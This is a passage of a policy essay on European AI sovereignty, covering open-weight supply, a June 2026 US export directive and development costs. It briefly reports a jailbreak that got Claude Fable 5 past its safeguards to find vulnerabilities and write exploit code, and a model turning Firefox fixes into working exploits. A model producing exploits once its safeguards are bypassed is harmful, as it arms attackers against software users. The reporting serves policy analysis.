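head start = attacker's lag − defender's lag.

If a criminal uses GLM-5.3, which is six or seven months behind the frontier, a bank with the best closed model has that long to find flaws the criminal cannot yet find. A bank that also runs GLM-5.3 has no head start, and one whose model is eight months behind in hacking would trail the criminal. Large 4's Cybench result suggests it may do better at hacking than in general, but models that trail the frontier tend to look strongest on public sets of puzzles like this one. Against a hostile state with the best models in the world, the bank with GLM-5.3 would be six or seven months behind.

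Finding a flaw early also doesn't protect users until the repair reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in the source code before shipping them to users. The model used these fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal stored passwords. An attacker with a model months behind the frontier can thus exploit a flaw before the defender's finished fix reaches users. Faster updates would help Firefox users more than a better model would.

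Barczentewicz extends the argument to intelligence, military uses and financial markets, but gives no evidence for these. It fits trading well, because the first firm to buy an underpriced share pushes the price up, and a firm that uses a model to find it a month later earns nothing. It also fits parts of intelligence and war, such as breaking into an enemy's network or protecting one's own. Much of a defence ministry's AI use, such as translating documents, planning maintenance and summarising reports, is closer to the insurer's claims, and a model several months old is good enough for it.

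Where the argument does hold, it supports having access to the very best model. A self-hosted Kimi doesn't provide that, and neither would a European model four months behind, which is what many supporters of building hope for. A European model would have to match the frontier, which Schnitzer's group estimated would cost hundreds of billions of euros. The alternative is a dependable arrangement with the leading companies, which is why Barczentewicz and Schnitzer's group both concentrate on bargaining for access.

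An ordinary subscription would not be enough either, because the best closed models refuse many security tasks. Mistral advertises that defenders can run Large 4 without such refusals. To use a closed model for those tasks, a European bank or power company needs a place in a restricted programme like Glasswing, for which Anthropic initially chose only American partners. Without one, its security team may find a capable open model more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses the work. But a criminal could download the same open model and be just as well equipped.

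## Whether foreign models can be taken away

A European bank that wants the strongest model for its cyber defence depends on an American company and on the American government, which cut foreigners off for eighteen days in June 2026. Nobody can switch off weights that have been downloaded. The slower risk is that their makers stop publishing new ones.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to all customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

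The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, close to midnight in Brussels, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

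The order applied to people rather than places, so a French engineer in San Francisco lost access just as one in Lyon did. Running Claude from a data centre in Frankfurt would not have helped either of them.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most companies could go back to what they had used the week before. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns especially about software that adopts the latest model automatically, since it may stop working when that model is withdrawn. It also calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

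On the Sunday, Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman for tech sovereignty, agreed that the new models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). He also called the episode "a further illustration" of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, according to the Reuters text in The Star, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). He promised to examine the consequences for European users and threatened no countermeasure. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, was more alarmed. Its *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the suspension as a sign of trends that have been building for some time.

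Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It found that weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. But if the finding is right, the order took a tool away from European defenders while attackers could still download a free model that could do the same job.

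On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including all the foreign ones. For a European power company that wants to find the holes in its systems before criminals do, the fact that American organisations regained access first is more worrying than the length of the suspension.

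Under the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. It also promised the government early access to future models so officials can test them before a broad release. By August the White House had a voluntary framework under which any company can submit closed models for review, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

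These arrangements make another overnight shutdown less likely, since officials will now raise objections before customers have the model. They also make it easier to restrict a model without anybody noticing. DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A restriction before launch doesn't interrupt a service that European companies already use, and the Commission would find it harder to protest against a launch that reaches Europe three months late than against a service that is shut off on a Friday night.

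Some critics expect controls of this kind to fail. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus points out that American efforts to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s generally failed. The comparison is reassuring only for people who use open weights, because they can copy the model files as people copied encryption programs, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's servers.

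### How a downloaded model ages

A company that had Kimi K2.7 on its own servers would have noticed nothing on 12 June. If Moonshot stopped publishing, the copy would keep working but fall further behind every month:

lag after the cut-off = lag at the cut-off + months without a replacement.

A model that is five months behind when the supply stops is therefore 17 months behind a year later. A user 17 months behind in December 2026 would be using the equivalent of the best closed model of July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. The table converts the lag into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, first at the average pace of progress since September 2024 and then at the faster pace of 2026. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart.

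| Months without a new model | Lag in months | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 27 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | 11 | 13 | 25 |
| 12 | 17 | 20 | 38 |
| 24 | 29 | 34 | 65 |

An eighteen-day interruption like the one in June adds about half a month to the lag, which hardly any user of open weights would notice. Two years without a replacement model would be serious for anyone whose competitors had a newer one, though not for routine office work.

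The same arithmetic shows when a European model would start to help. If a European developer stays *E* months behind the frontier and the last foreign model was *L* months behind at the cut-off, the European model overtakes it after *E* − *L* months. Large 4 is roughly eleven months behind. It would take about six months to overtake a frozen model that was five months behind, and about ten to overtake Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about one month behind.

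Training the old foreign weights further would push that date back. If a European team could recover a third of each month's progress this way, the half year would become nine months. The estimate also assumes that Mistral could keep its pace after the cut-off, which may be optimistic because developers learn from one another's open models and Mistral would lose access to new ones too.

A European developer is thus useful as a replacement if the supply stops for most of a year or longer. For a shorter interruption, copies of the models already released would be enough. Many users download weights from Hugging Face, an American company's website, and the US government could order it to remove Chinese models. A European archive of every important release would require little more than disks.

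### Is the supply drying up?

Western companies were once the main source of open weights. Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's open Llama models, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts. Meta has since kept its best models closed, but this hardly affected the Chinese laboratories because they could train their own by then. Laboratories that had only adapted Llama would have had to find another supplier.

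Alibaba has alternated between closed and open releases. It kept Qwen 3 Max closed, and earlier this year it offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. It then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, but closed Qwen4-Max in November. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the decision on Qwen 3.6 was commercial. Alibaba's large cloud business gives it the machines to serve customers itself, and it wants to sell them other services. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba staff argued over releases in January, when engineers wanted to release everything and managers gave more weight to revenue. ByteDance, another large Chinese company, keeps its Doubao models closed.

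The Chinese government could do more damage than any one company. In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, the talks covered both open-weight and closed models, but officials had decided nothing, and any limits might apply only to future models.

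On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involved in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not apply to technology that is already public, and exports of open-source technology would get simplified licences. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, which the draft does not cover.

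The draft covers the transfer of models that Europeans can run themselves but not online services, which send customers' documents to servers the developer controls. From a European point of view, this is the wrong way round. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If officials applied that wording strictly to general-purpose models, it could cover the best of them, since a model that writes good code can usually find flaws in code too. GLM-5.3, which does both, was available for download that same week.

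So far Beijing has applied the new system gently. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the draft. Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open releases and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also assured companies that they could keep selling "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even if officials refuse no registrations this year, the system lets them do so later.

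Meanwhile, companies have kept releasing open weights. Releases since the draft include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a small Qwen4 model from Alibaba, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) counted eight major companies offering commercially relevant open weights. Five are Chinese, two (Meta and Nvidia) are American, and Mistral is the only European one. Adding Amazon and DeepSeek, which IntuitionLabs left out, brings the total to ten. That is a healthy supply, but the nine foreign companies are all subject to either the Chinese or the American government.

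### Free weights with conditions

A developer can also limit access through the licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) lets anyone use the weights for free, except larger companies that sell access to models. Such a company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months (clause quoted in Willison, 2026). The threshold counts all revenue, not only hosting revenue, so a telecoms group with a tiny hosting business would have to negotiate with Moonshot. A hospital that runs the model for its own staff would not need an agreement.

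The condition doesn't stop European companies from hosting the model, but it may weaken price competition between hosts, which is one of the benefits of open models. When the K3 weights came out, seven providers were offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged the same amount. They may have been matching Moonshot's own price, or their agreements with Moonshot may have left them little room to undercut it. Alibaba followed with a similar condition, asking outside hosts of Qwen 3.8 for a share of their revenue.

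Contracts also make a Chinese model easier for Washington to ban. Until K3, an American cloud company could download the weights and sell access without any dealings with Moonshot, and the former Biden administration official Peter Harrell has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit that. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that the new licence changes the legal relationship, and a government can forbid a contract or payment much more easily than the use of a public file. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that Kimi's success had revived efforts at a ban. A European company that uses Kimi through an American cloud could lose access if Washington banned it, so a European host or the company's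 own servers would be safer.

MiniMax's terms are more restrictive than Moonshot's. A 2026 licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts, requires prior written permission for any commercial use of a MiniMax model. According to Atlas Cloud, MiniMax bars users in the EU, Britain, South Korea and the United States from using the weights of its H3 model or the model's outputs. Atlas Cloud sells access to hosted models, so it has a reason to stress the limits on self-hosting, but it cites the clauses. MiniMax still offers H3 to Europeans as an online service.

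A licence like that cuts off only law-abiding users. Criminals can still download the model from the internet and ignore the terms, but a bank's lawyers will not let the bank use it. New terms normally apply only to new versions, so organisations that hold older weights under a permissive licence such as DeepSeek's can keep using them.

### Why Chinese companies give weights away

Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, gave the commercial reasons for releasing open weights in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but after R1 made DeepSeek famous, Z.ai's managers decided that open weights would win attention first and paying customers later. Li added that a Chinese company has little choice but to release its weights if it wants American customers, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its online service. Webster adds that Chinese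 start-ups lack the chips to serve millions of users while training their next model, and that publishing weights lets others serve some of those users on their own machines.

The Chinese state gains too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has about 5% of America's computing power. Because the weights are published, developers everywhere improve Chinese models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their processors to them. Chinese models also spread Chinese standards in developing countries, which Zhang Huibin, a law professor, calls "using technology to carry rules". Like European supporters of sovereign models, China's government, banks and army want models that they can run offline on secret data and that no supplier can cut off.

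Several of these motives could fade. A company with plenty of chips and a cloud business has less need for other people's machines to run its models. Alibaba is roughly in that position, and a start-up might reach it if the US relaxed its chip controls. American restrictions meant to slow China down may therefore be part of the reason Europe gets free Chinese models.

China could also stop publishing weights if its models catch up. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights hardly endangers China, because the only adversary with enough compute to make dangerous use of them is the United States, which has stronger models anyway. Webster argues that Beijing can be relaxed about safety as long as dangerous behaviour is likely to appear first in American laboratories, which gives it time to block a release. Both arguments assume that Chinese models are behind, so they have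 become weaker now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models.

Webster expects Beijing to step in only when it sees a security risk that it cannot reduce in other ways and that outweighs the economic benefits. The most likely triggers are a serious cyberattack on Chinese systems or evidence that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. He doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough, since China already monitors its internet closely. Even after an incident, the government might only stop the most advanced releases or require better safeguards.

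Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules along these lines. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish anything vital to national security. The October draft has much in common with the lower two tiers. If Beijing adopted the whole scheme, Europeans would probably still get decent Chinese models, but the best ones might stay in China. The lag of the best open model would jump by some months and perhaps stay at that level, which would be much less harmful than the steady ageing shown in the table above.

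### How many suppliers are enough?

Suppose each supplier of good open weights has a 30% chance of stopping within the next few years for its own reasons, such as a new business plan. If six suppliers decided independently, the chance that all of them stopped would be 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand. But a government can stop all the companies in its country at once. If *g* is the chance of that, *s* the chance that a single company stops by itself and *n* the number of companies in the country, the chance that the country's supply ends is

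*g* + (1 − *g*) · *sⁿ*.

If *g* is 10%, and there are four good suppliers in China (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) and two in the United States (Amazon and Nvidia), the Chinese supply has about an 11% chance of ending and the American supply about 18%. The chance of losing both is about 2%. Four more Chinese companies would hardly change that figure, but a single supplier in a third jurisdiction, with the same chances of stopping, would cut it to about 0.7%.

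| Suppliers a user will accept | Chance that all stop | With one European supplier added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Chinese, 2 American | 2% | 0.7% |
| 8 Chinese, 2 American | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2 American only | 18% | 7% |

The percentages are guesses, but most others would show the same pattern. Once a country has two or three companies, the number of governments matters more than the number of companies. Organisations that refuse Chinese models gain the most from a European supplier because they have so few others. The third jurisdiction could also be Canada, Japan or South Korea, though the EU would have no more say over releases there than it has over releases in the United States.

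The calculation probably understates the danger in one respect, because it treats decisions in Washington and Beijing as unrelated. If criminals used downloaded weights to shut down hospitals in several countries, both governments might ban new releases in the same month, and the chance of that alone could be larger than 2%. Europe would then come under pressure to ban them as well, but it could make its own decision. Axios reported that Washington's August framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, which is some reassurance, but the framework would not stop officials from objecting before a release.

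The companies are also not fully independent of one another. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models partly on DeepSeek's outputs, so an end to Chinese releases would also hurt an American supplier. A European supplier counts in the table only for work its models can do, so Large 4 does not yet count for a user who needs a model within six months of the frontier.

### Chips

A European model would still need American processors. If the US government blocked their sale to Europe, Europe would have to rely on the processors it already had, whether it was running Large 4 or a downloaded copy of Kimi.

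A chip shortage would disrupt training more than use. The 3,800 processors that trained Large 4 could instead run about 475 copies of it, at eight processors a copy, if they were all of the same type. A government would face pressure to use its chips to keep hospitals and ministries running, which would delay training the next model.

China has been under a partial embargo since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them. Its laboratories have continued to develop models. Alvin Wang Graylin, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though engineers lose time adapting models to Chinese processors. Liang estimates that four Huawei chips match one of Nvidia's and that the shortage of compute leaves China two years behind, but in outside tests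 the best Chinese models are only months behind.

Europe could not count on doing as well as China. No European company makes processors for training large models that are comparable to Huawei's, and buying from Huawei would give Beijing the power over Europe's chip supply that Washington has now. The four largest Chinese technology companies also invested nearly $40 billion in AI in 2025, more than ten times what Mistral raised this September.

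An American chip embargo against Europe is less likely than another restriction on a single model. In June the American government acted against one company over one jailbreak, whereas a chip embargo would shut Nvidia and its customers out of a large market and would take a much deeper quarrel. But Europe would most need its own model during such a quarrel, so a programme meant to protect Europe against Washington has to buy its processors, including spares, beforehand.

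## What building costs and whether Europe could keep up

The $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported in December 2024 for training its V3 model covers only part of the cost of developing it. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million processor-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said in its technical report that the total left out all earlier research and experiments. People have nevertheless quoted the figure ever since as proof that strong models are cheap.

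### From one training run to a whole laboratory

The figure is believable for the single run it covers. Analysts estimate the cost of a run as

cost = *N* ÷ (*s* · *u* · 3,600) · *p*,

where *N* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *s* the number one processor can do in a second at best, *u* the share of that speed engineers achieve in practice, and *p* the rent for a processor-hour. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, at 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The Nvidia H800 processors DeepSeek used can do about 10¹⁵ a second. If engineers got 25% of that speed and paid $2 an hour, the training took 4.5 million hours and cost $9 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for 15% to 35% of top speed and $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives anything from about $5 million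 to $22 million.

Cost estimates based on rent also leave out the price of buying the machines. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 processors. Bruegel puts the price of Nvidia's AI chips at $30,000 each, and at that price the processors would have cost about $61 million.

Most of the spending on compute comes before the final training run. Companies run experiments at different scales to see which ideas work, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, the compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size and country,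 and final runs were the smaller part of the spending at all of them.

A laboratory also has to pay its staff and serve its users. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies. The Chinese companies' figures come from filings for their stock market listings, while Anthropic's come from press reports and are less certain.

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
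|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion with other costs (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other costs | counted under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
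| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

All three spent more on experiments and training than on anything else. Over a full year, MiniMax would have spent about $420 million and Z.ai about $620 million. These figures are the best available guide to what it cost to run a serious follower in 2025, and they are roughly a hundred times DeepSeek's famous figure.

Staff cost less than people tend to expect. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. A European team of 400 people at €200,000 each would cost €80 million a year, though the few engineers who have already led a very large training run can ask for far more.

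Developers rarely publish what they pay for data. Part of the cost is compute, because companies use models to write much of the training material. Some developers also pay publishers for text. According to Euronews, the Dutch project GPT-NL kept this cost down by promising news publishers a share of the model's eventual profits instead of a fee.

Companies that trail the frontier and publish their weights leave much of the cost of serving users to other companies, but also lose revenue. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, 张's Chinese summary of Epoch AI's research, reports that DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

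American AI budgets have since grown enormously. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute this year, roughly three times last year's budget (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

Bruegel warned in 2024 that training a single model would cost $60 billion by 2030 if the cost of training the largest models kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, the rate found in research it cited. It also assumed that AI chips lose all their value in under nine months. That looks too pessimistic, since Denain and Wu assume that H800 processors, a 2023 design, still rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour in 2025.

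### Mistral's money and Anthropic's

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of just over €21 billion. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that the money would power its models and pay for frontier research (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Its first round, in June 2023, raised €105 million, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised the company. A year before the latest round, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a little over half the present valuation.

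Some of the new money has public backing. Samsung led the round, and one of the two co-leaders was the roughly €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral has also borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data centre outside Paris.

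Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, it takes in Mistral's 2026 revenue target of €1 billion in about six days. It spends as much on compute in about a month as Mistral raised in its September funding round. On 30 September, Anthropic could draw on $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit.

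Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about €780 billion, close to the €800 billion that Monika Schnitzer's group thought Europe would need for a serious attempt to catch up, a sum that sounds extravagant next to any European budget. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the group's estimate covers three years and Anthropic's contracts may run much longer.

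Anthropic's accounts also show that it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, mainly because it had to buy compute at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under contracts lasting several years. A smaller company would find these higher prices hard to avoid, because only a company with large and reliable revenue can sign such contracts on Anthropic's scale. Mistral can get similar terms by building its own data centres, but it needs the money first.

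Constantin reports that Mistral wants to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and will seek more capital. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If OpenAI did so once more and Mistral met its target, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Mistral's would fall by a third, for example from 100 to 67.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price, the whole September round would pay for about 90 megawatts, and Mistral's 200-megawatt target would cost $7.6 billion. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Mistral could buy less up front by renting some of the capacity, but its later bills would be higher.

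### Chinese laboratories: close behind on smaller budgets

Chinese developers are the best evidence that a company can stay within months of the frontier without spending as much as its American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on research and training compute as Z.ai, assuming Z.ai kept spending at its first-half rate, and about 22 times as much as MiniMax. Yet in July 2026 CAISI placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind American models. In October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer still, at least on general tests. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated Moonshot's annual revenue at $1 billion, against $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI (China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026)).

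Chinese companies have done this with worse chips. Meituan, known for food delivery, announced in the summer that it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors (Fortune (2026)). The model is larger than Mistral Large 4, although size is a poor measure of quality. Rhodium estimates that investment in AI infrastructure will reach about $139 billion in China this year and $800 billion in the United States.

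Staying close to the frontier is no longer cheap, however. According to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), citing Rhodium, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 total averages nearly $7 billion per company, about twice what Mistral raised in September. The companies surely raised different amounts, and they may spend the money over several years. But anyone who cites Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that Europe could do the same on a small budget is probably relying on how little Chinese labs raised in 2025.

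Rhodium traces about a quarter of this year's direct investment in Chinese AI to state-owned funds and related bodies. In chips and servers, the state's share is 47%, and banks, most of them also state-owned, supply another 14%.

Money doesn't fully explain why Mistral is behind Z.ai, either. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, Z.ai was spending at a rate of about $620 million a year. Mistral doesn't appear to have had less money, yet GLM-5.3 came out two months before Large 4 and scored higher. Part of the reason may be that Mistral spreads its money across more activities, including building data centres and selling products and services to large companies, while Z.ai has been cutting back its custom work for governments and banks. Z.ai may also benefit from working in China, where several strong teams publish their weights and study one another's.

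### How followers keep up

A company that is behind pays less to reach the same level of performance, because by then processors have improved and engineers have found methods that need less computation. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. The European Commission notes that the cost of running models fell by more than 99% in two years.

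A simple formula shows how much a delay could save on training. Let *g* be the factor by which the leader's spending on a final run grows each year, and *f* the factor by which the cost of reaching a fixed level falls each year. A follower who stays *t* years behind then spends a fraction

(*g* · *f*)^(−*t*)

of what the leader spends now. Bruegel's source gives about 2.5 for *g*. If *f* is 4, which is only an assumption for illustration, the product is 10. A developer one year behind then pays a tenth of the leader's cost, one that is eight months behind pays about a fifth, and one that is four months behind pays nearly half. A month behind saves less than a fifth. The difference between "tolerably close" and "almost level" is therefore most of the bill.

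Moonshot cannot have spent over four-fifths as much as OpenAI, so either it had other help or Kimi is further behind than its index score suggests. The same goes for R1, which came out about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. For that gap, the formula would predict that R1 cost nearly half as much as o1, but Epoch AI's rough guess is that it needed a tenth of the computation.

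Laboratories that are behind catch up partly by learning from the leaders. Researchers publish methods, gossip, and change employers, and several left American laboratories for Mistral. Sometimes the news that something works is enough to make others put a lot of effort into it. After OpenAI released o1, other laboratories built reasoning models within months. Within seven months, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

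Epoch AI doubts that this alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Leaders can also copy from followers' papers. DeepSeek published a way of compressing what a model holds in memory while it writes, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and American companies could use both. Even if a follower understood a rival's new method on the day of release and started training at once, the run might take three months, and the leader would have made further progress by then.

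Distillation helps more because it favours whoever is behind. It also needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to a smaller model, which would cost $40,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting answers from Claude in more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks these may have come to 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1 million at the same price.

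DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the smaller versions lost more of R1's ability. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 79.8% of a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. The copy with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, the one with 7 billion 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the largest copy scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. Copies may also do better on tests than in ordinary work. A laboratory that wants a model to reason well still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

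Epoch AI concluded in April that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, so companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute would struggle to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come within three points of the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, closer than one would expect from that conclusion. Open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones by more on hidden tests and long hacking tasks.

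### Whether Europe could take the same route

European companies could do much of what Moonshot has done. Mistral can read the same papers, and European laboratories can buy Nvidia's best processors, while Chinese companies can't. A European company with Moonshot's budget could therefore buy more and better compute.

Distillation from American models would be harder. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. A company in Paris that broke them would risk a lawsuit in a court that could enforce its judgment. It could also damage its relations with American suppliers and investors, such as Nvidia, which both supplies Mistral and invests in it.

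Europeans can distil from Chinese models without breaking any contract, because DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights under the MIT licence, which allows distillation. But a model trained on answers from DeepSeek or Kimi will usually be slightly weaker than the original, as the Qwen models distilled from R1 were. The result would be a respectable European model, which may suit a ministry that refuses to run Chinese weights. A company that doesn't mind them would have no use for it, because it can download the stronger original for free.

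To do better than the free models, a European laboratory would need something their makers lack. It might discover better methods, but it can't plan on that. Data is a more promising advantage. A team with access to European hospital records or machine logs could train a model that beats Kimi at a particular job, but fine-tuning Kimi on the same data would cost far less.

The remaining issue is compute. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot have each been raising about $10 billion a year. To match their funding, a European laboratory would need around €9 billion a year from investors and governments. That is three times what Mistral raised in September, and almost as much each year as the public sector has set aside in total for all the AI gigafactories. With better chips, it might overtake the Chinese laboratories on that budget, but it would have to do so again every year, because a model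 that beat Kimi in the spring might be worse than the next Kimi by the summer.

Customers could cover some of the cost. According to Rhodium, Z.ai's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, so a follower can find buyers quickly once its models are good enough. Mistral already has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC. A laboratory that earned €2 billion a year would still have to raise €7 billion.

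Staying eight months to a year behind is much cheaper, and Mistral is managing it. A European laboratory that does no better than that would keep people in practice and serve customers who want a supplier under European law.

### What public programmes have produced

The European Union launched its €200 billion InvestAI plan in February 2025. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* describes the plan as an attempt to bring together governments, the European Investment Bank and private companies. About 70 companies, led by the American investor General Catalyst, had promised €150 billion, so most of the money was never public. EU officials repeatedly declined to say how the search for contributors was going when the magazine asked. The consultant Alexandra Mousavizadeh told the magazine that the plan was too bureaucratic and too slow.

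By July 2026 the part for AI gigafactories had become a call for bids for up to seven sites. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, the €30 billion expected from governments and investors would build about 0.9 gigawatts, rather than the 1.5 gigawatts suggested by the older cost of the Colossus data centre. The public share, up to €10 billion, would pay for about 0.3 gigawatts. Together, the sites would have less than half the compute that OpenAI alone was using at the end of last year.

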